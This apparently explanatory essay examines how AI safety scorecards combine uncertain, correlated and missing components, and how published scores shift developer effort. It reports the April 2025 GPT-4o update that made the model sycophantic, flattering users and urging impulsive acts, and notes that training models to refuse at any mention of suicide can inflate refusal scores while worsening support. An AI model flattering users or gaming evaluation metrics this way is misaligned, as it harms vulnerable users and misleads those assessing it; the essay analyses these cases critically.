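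### Why noise makes strict rules harsher

Taking the lowest of several uncertain results tends to select one that is too low by chance. Suppose a system's true value is 80 on all four components, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The expected average of the four results is 80, but the expected minimum is about 75 (80 − 1.03 × 5).

The problem grows with the number of components and the size of their errors. The expected minimum is about 73 with eight components, and between 71 and 72 with four components if one has an error of 15 instead of 5. Adding a poorly measured user-harm component would therefore lower the scores of systems that treat their users well, and a company with a rough user study would look worse than an equally safe one with a precise study.

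EU guidance recommends a "one-out, all-out" rule for lakes, under which the worst biological element, such as fish or algae, determines a lake's status. *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes* (Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 repeat samples for each of five groups of organisms in ten Polish lakes. Under this rule, errors made a lake's status look worse more often than better, and this bias increased with uncertainty. Averaging reduced the bias but raised the risk of failing to protect the most sensitive organisms.

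*Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters* (2013) finds that the strict rule of taking the lowest score works acceptably when the elements respond to different pressures and the uncertainty isn't high. Adding elements is especially problematic if they all respond to the same pressure. By the same reasoning, an AI scorecard with three similar refusal tests should merge their results before taking the minimum. Otherwise, testing the same weakness three times makes an unluckily low score more likely.

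Pass marks have the same problem. If the pass mark is 75 on each component, the system with true values of 80 would fail at least one component about half the time. A system with a true value of 70 on one component and 80 on the others would pass all four about 9% of the time.

### How much evidence a pass mark needs

A builder can guard against lucky passes by requiring the low end of a confidence interval to be at or above the pass mark. With a standard error of 5 and one-sided 95% confidence, a system would need a measured result of at least 83.2 to pass a mark of 75. A system whose true value is 80 would then pass a single component only about a quarter of the time. Giving it a 90% chance would require a standard error of about 1.7, which takes nearly nine times as much data if the errors come only from sampling.

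Rare failures require larger samples because finding none doesn't rule out a low rate. Lonkar gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n independent cases without an error as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). To show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 0.1% of relevant conversations, a tester would need about 2,995 conversations without a failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4,740. A scorecard with four such pass marks would need about 4,380 error-free cases for each to give 95% confidence in all four together.

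These figures assume independent cases. A hundred conversations with the same person, or a hundred versions of one test scenario, provide much less information than a hundred unrelated ones. The figures also measure bad replies rather than harm to users.

The evidence on user harm can sometimes support a low pass mark even when it can't support an exact score. If the mark is 40, B passes because its whole range, 50 to 90, is above it. A's range of 20 to 80 includes the mark, so A might fail. The scorecard should then report "not demonstrated" for A and leave it out of the ranking. This is probably the most useful rule for a hard-to-measure component, because it requires only enough evidence to rule out an unacceptable result.

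### When the component is missing

None of these formulas helps if the score has no component for user harm. If it covers only refusals, jailbreaks and privacy, A beats B by 85 to 75 on the arithmetic mean, by 84.9 to 74.9 on the geometric mean and by 80 to 70 on the minimum. Both clear a pass mark of 40, and there is no user-harm score to trigger a cap.

Existing strict rules don't account for unmeasured harms. *Uncertainty of chemical status in surface waters* classifies water using only the substances that have been measured, so an unmeasured pollutant can't lower the result. CMS applies its safety cap only to hospitals with at least three safety measures. If a hospital has none, CMS leaves out the safety group and increases the other weights in proportion, so the hospital can still get five stars.

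A scorecard's builder can close the gap by withholding the total for any system without a result on the critical component. CMS comes close to this by requiring at least three measures in either the mortality or the safety group, but a hospital can meet that requirement with mortality measures alone. If an AI scorecard required a sound measurement of user harm, almost no company would currently get a total.

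## Error bars, bounds and break-even values

A scorecard can publish a range for its total instead of withholding the total or printing one exact number. The total can be uncertain for several different reasons, and each requires its own method.

| Why the total is uncertain | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Another sample of prompts would give a slightly different refusal rate | Standard errors and confidence intervals |
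| Disagreement between judges | Two clinicians grade the same reply differently | A separate total for each judge |
| Choices in building the score | A geometric mean would rank the systems differently | Recalculation with many sets of choices |
| Ignorance | Nobody has measured user harm | Bounds and break-even values |

Adding test prompts reduces random error, but it doesn't determine which formula is best or provide any information about harms the prompts don't cover.

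### Random error

A component's standard error is the typical size of its random error. If the errors of the components are independent, the variance of a weighted average is:

variance of total = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ²

Each σ is the standard error of one component, and the square root of the variance is the standard error of the total. Suppose System A's results for refusals, jailbreaks and privacy each have a standard error of 2 points, while its estimated protection from user harm has a standard error of 15. With equal weights, the variance is (4 + 4 + 4 + 225) / 16 = 14.8, so the total has a standard error of about 3.8. The user-harm estimate contributes about 95% of the variance.

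If the builder leaves out user harm, the variance drops to (4 + 4 + 4) / 9 = 1.33 and the standard error to about 1.2. The score now looks more than three times as precise because it covers less. Anyone choosing between the two scorecards by the size of their error bars would pick the one that omits user harm.

By the same formula, halving the error on user harm would reduce the total's standard error from 3.85 to 2.1, while halving the errors on all three tests would reduce it only to 3.77.

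Errors often aren't independent. If one automated grader marks all three tests and is too lenient, it raises all three results together. The formula then needs an extra term, 2wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, for each pair of components, where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their errors. With correlations of 0.5 among the three tests, the standard error of the three-component score rises from 1.2 to 1.6, but the standard error of the four-component score hardly changes. If the error on user harm also has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the other errors, the four-component score's standard error rises to 4.6.

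Correlated errors can also make comparisons more precise, because an error that affects two systems equally cancels out of the gap between their scores. If A and B each have a standard error of 3.85 and their errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of 5.4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the same strict panel judged both systems, the gap's standard error is only 2.4. Two systems can therefore have overlapping error bars even when there is good evidence that they differ. A scorecard that ranks systems should give standard errors for the gaps as well as for the totals.

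### Confidence regions for a compliance score

Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, apply this reasoning to a score that its makers had reported only as a single value. The score combines a model's accuracy, its robustness to disturbed inputs, and its explainability, which they measure by how much predictions change when testers remove information. All three come from the same test cases, so an unusual batch can affect all three at once.

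The researchers estimated the correlations between the three components with a paired bootstrap. They drew 300 cases at random, allowing repeats, from their results for 300 loan applicants in a well-known German credit dataset, and recalculated all three components on the same draw. They did this 2,000 times to measure how much each component varied and how far the components varied together. This gave them an interval for the total and a confidence region, the set of combinations of the three values that fit the data reasonably well.

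In tests on simulated data with known true scores, the method's intervals, meant to contain the true score 95% of the time, did so 94% to 97% of the time. When the samples for each component were drawn separately, as if the errors were independent, they did so between 80% and nearly 100% of the time.

If p components contribute equally to the error and their average correlation is ρ, the correct interval is √(1 + (p − 1)ρ) times as wide as the one that assumes independence. With three components and an average correlation of 0.3, it is about 26% wider.

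For the credit models, assuming independence changed the width of a single model's interval by about 3% at most, and usually made it slightly too wide. The assumption mattered much more when the researchers multiplied the scores of two models tested on the same applicants. The combined score was 0.83, with an interval from 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming independence gave an interval from 0.796 to 0.857, which is 24% narrower.

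Sokolov and colleagues pass a system if its whole interval is above the threshold, fail it if the whole interval is below, and call it "undecided" if the threshold falls inside. With a threshold of 0.79, the two-model score would pass if the errors were independent, but the correct verdict is "undecided". They also propose a signed certificate that records the score, interval, method and expiry date, which is 90 days after issue in their example. An expiry date would suit chatbots because companies replace them often.

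When a score uses its lowest component as the total, the usual intervals can be unreliable if two components are nearly tied for lowest. A builder who uses this rule should publish the interval for each component.

The intervals cover only the sampling error in the three things measured, which don't include harm to the applicants. A lender's model could have a very precise compliance score and still push people into debts they can't repay. Collecting more test cases would narrow the intervals but still leave that harm unmeasured.

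### Disagreement between judges

When experts grade a component, the builder usually averages their grades and might calculate a standard error by dividing the spread of their errors by the square root of the number of judges. This assumes that each judge makes independent mistakes. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of r between judges, the variance of the average of n judges is:

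σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 15, the average grade from seven independent judges has a standard error of 5.7. If the judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 11.3, and adding more judges can't bring it below 10.6. A shared mistake doesn't make judges disagree, so the builder can't detect it by comparing their grades.

Some disagreement is about how bad a harm is, rather than error in measuring it. Two judges might agree that a chatbot makes 2% of its users emotionally dependent, but one might give it 30 and the other 70. The average of 50 matches neither judge's view, and more evidence about users wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

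Calculating the total separately for each judge is more informative. It could show, for example, that four of seven judges put B ahead of A, which an average of all seven grades would hide. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, but it could publish the highest and lowest total for each company without naming any reviewer.

### Choices in building the score

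To find out how much a ranking depends on the builder's choices, someone can recalculate the score many times with different ones. In the procedure that the OECD recommends, the analyst:

1. lists the defensible options for each choice, such as three ways to weight the components;
2. picks one option at random for every choice;
3. calculates the scores and ranks the systems;
4. repeats this many times;
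5. reports each system's median rank and the range that contains the middle 90% of its ranks.

The handbook tries this on the Technology Achievement Index, which compares countries on eight indicators such as patents, internet use and schooling. Each run left out at most one indicator and used one of three scaling methods, one of three weighting methods and one of three aggregation methods. If the weighting method relied on expert opinion, the run used the weights of one of 20 experts.

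Among the 23 countries, those at the top and bottom kept fairly stable ranks, but those in the middle moved a lot. The aggregation rule affected ranks the most, followed by the choice of indicators and of expert. With equal weights, South Korea ranked fifth with an arithmetic mean, ninth with a method based on pairwise comparisons and sixteenth with a geometric mean. The OECD concludes that if the options reflected the lack of consensus among experts, the index would not be a robust measure of technological achievement.

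The analyst has to vary the choices together because they interact. For most of the countries, more than half of the variance in rank came from combinations of choices, which the analyst would have missed by changing one choice at a time. The Netherlands, for instance, ranked high when the analyst combined a geometric mean with one weighting method, and low when the analyst combined pairwise comparisons with another.

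Systems A and B are simple enough to try every combination. Suppose user harm has its middle values of 50 and 70, and the builder considers these options:

- include all four components, or leave out any one of them;
- weight the components equally, or give user harm half the weight;
- use an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

This gives 18 different versions of the score, because the choice of weights makes no difference when user harm is missing. B leads in 12, A leads in five, and they tie in one. If a scorecard published only the equally weighted arithmetic mean of all four components, readers would see A ahead and would not learn that B leads in most of the other versions.

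But 12 out of 18 doesn't mean that B has a two-thirds chance of being safer. The count depends on which options the builder thought of, and here half of the weighting options give user harm a high weight. Adding three more that give user harm a low weight would change the count without changing the chatbots. This kind of analysis can show that a ranking is fragile, but it is weaker evidence that a ranking is right. If none of the versions includes user harm, the ranking may be stable across all of them and still reverse when someone measures that harm.

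Some similar analyses test much less. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities, derived from over 1,200 recorded incidents. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means riskier. Likelihood and impact together have a weight of 0.35, and five modifiers, such as how sensitive the setting is and how much risk remains after safeguards, share the rest.

The researchers then varied the inputs at random 1,000 times for each of ten vulnerabilities. Discriminatory outcomes had a score of 0.770 with a standard deviation of 0.011. This small spread mostly reflects the researchers' assumptions, because they chose how much each input could vary. The spreads they assumed for the five modifiers are enough to produce a standard deviation of about 0.010.

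Muhammad and colleagues kept the weights at their default values and left alternatives to future work. Giving all six parts equal weight would lower the score for discriminatory outcomes to 0.717, by almost five of the reported standard deviations. It would raise the score for the abuse of feedback loops from 0.438 to 0.558, by more than ten standard deviations, moving it from the "low" tier to "moderate". The order of the vulnerabilities would stay the same, because they all have the same modifiers in this example, but an organisation that uses the tiers to decide what to fix would act differently.

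### Bounds for an unknown component

These methods are little help when a component's value is unknown and there is no sample from which to estimate it. The economist Charles Manski developed an approach to such problems called partial identification. It starts with the full range of values consistent with the evidence and narrows that range only by adding explicitly stated assumptions.

If the measured components have a weighted average of R and the unknown one has a weight of w, the bounds on the total are:

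- lowest total = (1 − w)R + w × lowest possible value
- highest total = (1 − w)R + w × highest possible value

With equal weights, System A's total is at least 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 20 = 68.75 and at most 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 80 = 83.75. System B's total is between 68.75 and 78.75. These ranges overlap, so the evidence doesn't determine which system is safer.

Calculating bounds for the gap between two systems is better than comparing their separate ranges. For example, if A and B were apps built on the same model, and there were good reason to think they protected users equally well, A would lead by exactly 7.5 points whatever the shared value was. The ranges for their totals would still overlap.

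This is how the bounds on the gap narrow as the builder adds assumptions, each on top of the ones before:

| Assumption about user harm | A's total minus B's |
|---|---|
| None | −17.5 to 32.5 |
| A is between 20 and 80, and B between 50 and 90 | −10 to 15 |
| B protects users at least as well as A | −10 to 7.5 |
| B's advantage is at most 30 points | 0 to 7.5 |
| A is exactly 50 and B exactly 70 | 2.5 |

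Each successive row gives a narrower answer but is easier to dispute. A reader who accepts the first four rows can conclude that A's total is at least as high as B's. A reader who doubts that B's advantage is limited to 30 points can accept only the first three, which leave the order undetermined. A scorecard that printed only the last row would hide the assumptions that narrowed the answer most.

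Bounds can look like a confidence interval. With a middle value of 50 for user harm and the standard errors used earlier, A's total has a 95% interval of 76.25 ± 7.5, which is almost the same as its bounds. But the interval implies that a total near 76 is much more likely than one near 69, and the bounds don't. Someone who read the bounds as an interval would be too confident that A's total was near the middle.

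The measured components also have sampling error, which adds to the uncertainty. If each of the three tests has a standard error of 2, the builder should extend A's bounds by about 1.7 points at each end. A million more test prompts would eliminate most of that extension but leave the 15 points between the original bounds.

If nothing is known about a component, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. One system is certain to lead another only if its lead on the measured components is more than 100w / (1 − w) points, where w is the weight of the unknown component. This is 33 points for a weight of 0.25 and 11 points for a weight of 0.1. Few pairs of leading chatbots differ by 33 points, so a scorecard that entered 0 to 100 for user harm would probably fail to rank most of them. The lowest and highest versions of the AI Pluralism Index have the same problem.

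Such a result still shows that the published ranking depended on something nobody had measured, but it doesn't help anyone choose a chatbot. The bounds become useful when some evidence rules out the extremes, such as a trial that excludes very large effects or agreement among experts that a score below 20 is implausible.

### Break-even weights and values

Wide bounds can still settle a question if the answer is the same everywhere inside them. A break-even calculation looks for the point at which the answer changes. If a and b are the true values of user harm for A and B, and w is its weight, the gap between their totals is:

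A − B = 10(1 − w) + w(a − b)

The 10 is A's lead on the three measured components. In the worst case for A, a is 20 and b is 90, so the gap is 10 − 80w. If w is less than 0.125, this gap is above zero, and A leads whatever the true values are within their ranges.

The invoice-processing company gave user harm a weight of 5%, so it can choose A without waiting for better evidence. The school gave it 40%, which leaves the order undetermined. With the middle values of 50 and 70, the gap is 10 − 30w and the break-even weight is one third, so B is ahead at the school's weight. But no weight guarantees a win for B, because in the best case for A the gap is 10 + 20w, which is always positive.

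The builder can also fix the weight and solve for the break-even value of the unknown component. With equal weights, B overtakes A only if it is more than 30 points better on user harm. If B's true value is 70, A's would have to be below 40. A researcher then only needs to find out whether A's value is above or below 40. A rough study that put it between 50 and 75 would leave A's exact total uncertain but would show that A stays ahead.

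This depends on the assumption about B. If B's true value could be as high as 90, A would need at least 60, and the same study would no longer be enough to settle the question. A builder who publishes a break-even value should therefore also publish the values assumed for everything else.

### Break-even analysis in US regulation

US agencies have long faced a similar problem. Before issuing a major regulation, they have to compare its costs with its benefits, and some benefits, such as privacy or dignity, have no obvious dollar value. A 1993 executive order that still governs the process tells them to include benefits that are difficult to quantify "but nevertheless essential to consider" (quoted in McCabe (2026), *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*). In March 2025 the White House confirmed that the 1993 order remained in force and that agencies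 must still weigh costs and benefits, even when they repeal rules (Clark (2025), *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*).

The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB issued a new version in 2023 but rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains. The 2003 text recommends break-even analysis, which it also calls threshold analysis, when an agency can't quantify effects that are likely to be important. The agency works out how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost.

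Suppose a rule requiring chatbots to interrupt very long conversations would cost $50 million a year. If avoiding one serious mental-health crisis is worth $100,000, the rule breaks even when it prevents 500 crises a year. With 100 million users, that is one crisis per 200,000 users. No trial could feasibly detect such a small effect, but officials can at least discuss whether it is plausible.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 headed the OMB office that reviews regulations, has defended break-even analysis. He argues that it requires officials to state what they would need to believe to justify a rule, when they would otherwise rely on intuition. He also recognises that officials can't judge whether a rule's benefit reaches the threshold without some idea of the benefit's lower or upper bound, or a similar benefit that they have already valued.

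Critics of cost-benefit analysis worry about how it treats effects that have no number. The Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* objected that agencies had essentially ignored such benefits in practice. The draft guidelines let these benefits tip a close decision but not serve as "trump cards". The group thought this might mean that an agency had to show a net benefit in dollars before anything else could count.

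Break-even analysis partly answers this objection, because it shows how large the unquantified benefit must be to justify the measured costs, however large those costs are. But it works only if someone can judge whether the benefit is that large. A threshold of one crisis per 200,000 users sounds so low that officials might accept it without any evidence that interruptions prevent crises. Similarly, a reader who learns that B must be 30 points better than A on user harm gains little without knowing what 30 points mean for users.

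In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the agency did so because it had presented its earlier figures with more certainty than was warranted. The EPA said it would still quantify the reduction in emissions and would consider other methods.

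In Random Lengths News' *When Lives Don't Count* (2026), the environmental lawyer John Walke replies that expressing such uncertainty is "what the ranges are for". An earlier EPA study, for example, estimated the benefits of Clean Air Act rules from 1970 to 1990 at between $5.6 trillion and $49.4 trillion, compared with costs of $0.5 trillion. The highest estimate is almost nine times the lowest, but even the lowest is more than ten times the cost, so benefits exceed costs across the whole range. A single new rule could be much closer to breaking even, and a range would show that too.

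McCabe, a former EPA official, argues that without the dollar values decision-makers have no clear way to compare costs with health benefits. According to Mondaq, the effect on the rules themselves is more limited, because the Clean Air Act directs the agency to set standards without weighing costs against the dollar value of better health. The published comparison still understates the benefits, because a missing benefit counts as zero in a sum of costs and benefits. A weighted average instead treats a missing component as equal to the average of the others.

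### When a best guess is better than a range

Bounds don't show which values inside a range are more likely. If nearly everyone who has studied A thinks its protection from user harm is between 40 and 60, a range of 20 to 80 omits that information. A subjective probability distribution can include it by showing how likely someone thinks each value is. The reader can also use the distribution to calculate an average result, which is useful for a buyer who makes many similar decisions and can accept being wrong in some of them.

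A distribution makes most sense when there is something to base it on, such as results from similar chatbots or estimates from experts whose past estimates were well calibrated. Without that, it can produce very exact probabilities from almost no evidence. Suppose A's and B's values are independent, and every value within each range is equally likely. With equal weights on the four components, A then has a two-thirds chance of having the higher total. If A's value instead has a 70% chance of being between 20 and 40, with values equally likely within that part and within the rest of its range, B has a 56% chance of having the higher total. Both distributions fit the ranges, so we can't use the evidence that produced the ranges to choose which probability to publish.

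Treating all values in a range as equally likely isn't neutral either, because the result depends on how the range is expressed. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms between one in 1,000 and one in 100 users. If every rate from 1 to 10 per 1,000 is equally likely, the middle estimate is 5.5 per 1,000. But if every number of users per case from 100 to 1,000 is equally likely, the middle estimate is one in 550, or about 1.8 per 1,000, which is about a third of the first estimate.

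A builder who publishes a best guess should therefore publish the bounds beside it and explain what the guess is based on. If the best guess favours A but the bounds allow either order, readers can see that the ranking depends on the guess and decide whether they trust that guess enough for their purpose.

People who don't trust any distribution may still have to choose a system now. The worst possible total is 68.75 for both systems, so comparing worst cases doesn't help. Another option is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the number of points by which the chosen system could turn out to be worse than the other. With equal weights, the largest regret is 10 points for A and 15 for B, so this rule favours A. With the school's weight of 40% on user harm, it is 22 points for A and 18 for B, so the rule favours B.

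## How developers and readers respond to a published score

The calculations for Systems A and B treat the systems' true values as fixed, but a published score gives developers a reason to change those values. Suppose A's engineers have a spare month and could use it to raise either the system's refusal result by six points or its protection from user harm by 12. If the score averages only refusals, jailbreaks and privacy, the work on refusals adds two points to it and the work on user harm adds none. If the score also included an exact result for user harm, the work on user harm would add three points and the work on refusals 1.5. Leaving out user harm can therefore make the score less accurate and users less safe.

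### Why effort follows measurement

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

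In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a private cost for it. Pay consists of a fixed amount plus a reward for each unit of measured performance, which includes some random error. The worker dislikes risk. If the employer can measure only one of two tasks, the best reward is:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ describes how much more costly effort on one task becomes when the worker puts more effort into the other. The reward is smaller when the worker is more averse to risk (r) or the measure has a larger error variance (σ²), because both terms are in the denominator.

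The table uses a perfect measure, with B₁ and B₂ both equal to 10 and C₁₁ and C₂₂ both equal to 1:

| How the tasks interact | C₁₂ | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on one makes the other more costly | 0.8 | 2 |
| They don't affect each other | 0 | 10 |
| Effort on one makes the other less costly | −0.5 | 15 |

If effort on the unmeasured task were worth 20 in the top row, the formula would give a reward of −6, so the worker would lose money for doing well on the measured task. Sometimes the best contract has no reward at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure how fast a builder works but not how carefully, if a job done without any care is worthless.

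That proof assumes that the builder has a single pool of attention, so giving more of it to speed leaves less for care. It also assumes that people will do some work without a reward, since otherwise a fixed wage would produce no effort. Unlike the builder, AI companies can hire more staff, and the makers of a scorecard don't pay them. Any reward comes from customers, investors or regulators who care about the score, so a scorecard that nobody reads shouldn't distort anything.

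Training a model to recognise that someone is in danger might improve both its refusals of self-harm requests and its support for people in distress. But training it to refuse at the first mention of suicide could improve its results on refusal tests while making its support worse.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. An AI company could similarly assign user wellbeing to a separate team and not judge that team by benchmark results.

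Nursing homes provide some evidence for the theory. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied homes after a US policy made their results on certain quality measures public. Scores improved on the published measures and got worse on the others. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality, so they had probably shifted effort toward the published measures.

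Some improvements are also temporary. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that nursing homes improved in several core areas in response to inspections, but that nearly all of these improvements disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. The ratings still predicted which homes were better. When companies prepare for an evaluation, their scores can therefore all be too high and still rank them usefully, unless some companies prepare much more than others.

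### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before launch:

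| Check | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged |
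| Test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it hadn't made their work part of the launch process. OpenAI released the update because trial users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Training had a similar problem. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had earlier said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

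This case supports only part of Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument. Good results on what OpenAI measured outweighed a vague warning about something it didn't measure. But the company's account doesn't suggest that staff had neglected sycophancy to focus on work that improved the launch results. The launch decision was also based on internal tests, not a public scorecard, so it is better evidence of how managers treat a missing measurement than of how a published score redirects effort.

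It also supports expert judgement, since only the hands-on testers noticed anything wrong. However, testers may find many harmless updates slightly off, and OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to explain the known limitations of smaller updates. OpenAI made these promises within days of the withdrawal, too early to tell whether it would keep them. By October it was at least publishing estimates of how many users showed signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

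### Whether public grades change what companies do

There is little evidence that public safety grades have made AI companies safer, but there is some evidence about transparency. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), the researchers asked developers to submit reports, whereas in 2023 they had searched for public information themselves. Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. The researchers think the index probably contributed to this, but they acknowledge that it is very difficult to establish why companies change. Participation was voluntary, and only 14 of the 19 companies they contacted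 agreed, so a company that expected an embarrassing score could avoid getting one.

The drop in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. The researchers had revised the indicators, added companies and themselves gathered the information used to score six companies. Each change could have lowered the average even if no company had become more secretive. But some companies did become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes, for instance, that in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

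Five large companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle in 2025. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little incentive to be very transparent. If so, a scorecard might prevent the worst conduct without encouraging the best. Even this effect would be limited to disclosure, and a company can be open about a product that harms people.

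Evidence from facial recognition is closer to a test of product safety. Bommasani and colleagues describe an audit that found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups in systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. A year later, researchers found that these companies had reduced the differences considerably, while systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, still had large ones. This comparison makes it more likely that the audit caused the improvement, although it covers only five companies and the researchers didn't choose at random which to audit first.

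The Future of Life Institute's grades don't provide this kind of comparison. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Summer 2026 index, and several companies published fuller safety frameworks, but the Institute notes that US and EU compliance deadlines were also approaching. Meanwhile, despite any pressure from the grades, the four highest-ranked companies had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

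Researchers could follow Lu's method and compare practices that a scorecard grades with similar ungraded practices at the same companies. If only the graded practices improved, the scorecard would be a likely cause. If the ungraded ones got worse, the scorecard might be doing harm.

### Rules for companies that stay silent

A scorecard's rule for missing results also affects which results companies publish. Let w be the weight of user harm, R the average of the other components and x the company's true result for user harm. If the scorecard skips missing results, publishing x changes the company's total by w(x − R). If the scorecard replaces a missing result with a fixed value p, publishing x changes the total by w(x − p).

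The table shows what A's developer would gain or lose by publishing, with a weight of 0.25 and an R of 85:

| A's true result | Silence ignored | Silence scored as 0 | Silence scored as 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −16.25 | +5 | −5 |
| 50 | −8.75 | +12.5 | +2.5 |
| 80 | −1.25 | +20 | +10 |

If the scorecard ignores missing results, A's developer loses points by publishing any result within the plausible range, even a fairly good one. It could safely commission a private study, because it could withhold any result that wasn't exceptional. Scoring a missing result as 0 gives the developer a reason to publish, but scores A much lower than the evidence justifies.

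A scorecard might reasonably assign an estimated score of 40 to companies that don't publish a result. Any of them with a result above 40 would then gain by publishing it. This would lower the average among the rest, so the scorecard could lower its estimate, which would give more companies a reason to publish. In theory, this would continue until only the companies with the worst results hadn't published, but it works only if companies have a result to publish, can publish it cheaply and report it honestly.

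Hospital data provide some evidence of how much a score should penalize a company for not publishing results. *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes* compares hospitals in a stroke registry that publish their results with hospitals that don't. Patients received defect-free care 95.2% of the time at hospitals that published and 92.3% at those that didn't. Some difference remained after adjusting for the patients and the type of hospital. A scorecard could therefore justify a lower estimate for hospitals that don't publish, but not the worst possible score. The scorecard might also be unfair to a hospital that publishes a slightly below-average result, since that hospital could still be better than many that publish nothing.

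Rewards can encourage participation without inventing results for those who don't take part. *Hospital Characteristics and Early Enrollment Trends* examines a voluntary programme that publishes hospitals' results on heart procedures. About a third of eligible hospitals joined in its first three years, and participation increased when *U.S. News & World Report* included the programme in its hospital rankings.

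But stronger incentives to publish also encourage developers to publish flattering figures. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites earlier studies that found substantial underreporting on at least some of the quality measures that US nursing homes self-report. An AI company that chose its own definition and classifier for user harm would have even more freedom to underreport. A rule that penalises developers for not publishing should therefore come with outside checks on the figures.

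The Future of Life Institute sent its 2026 survey to nine companies. The five that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) all ranked above the four that didn't (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral). Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because it gives reviewers more evidence and is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, going from an F to an A on this indicator would add 4/60, or about 0.07 points, to a company's overall score. Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01 points. The institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

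Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV. The company releases models that people can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times about the survey.

Mistral's objection is reasonable for some indicators. For example, a company can't monitor what people do with a model on their own computers. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both scored higher. Mistral's silence doesn't easily explain its F for Current Harms either, because outsiders can benchmark its models without its help. Mistral also came last in EuroSafeAI's index, which uses only model tests. Its silence probably matters more for governance, where outsiders have less evidence.

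### What readers understand

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the EuroSafeAI dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. These are some of the results:

| Statement | People who chose 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| It is clear whether higher is better | 20 |
| I can easily find the source, method and limitations of a score | 15 |
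| I can distinguish missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't establish that an organisation is safe | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

At least ten people therefore felt they understood what the score meant but not what it left out. This is worrying for hard-to-measure harms, because a reader who doesn't know that the score leaves out mental health may take a good grade as reassurance about that risk.

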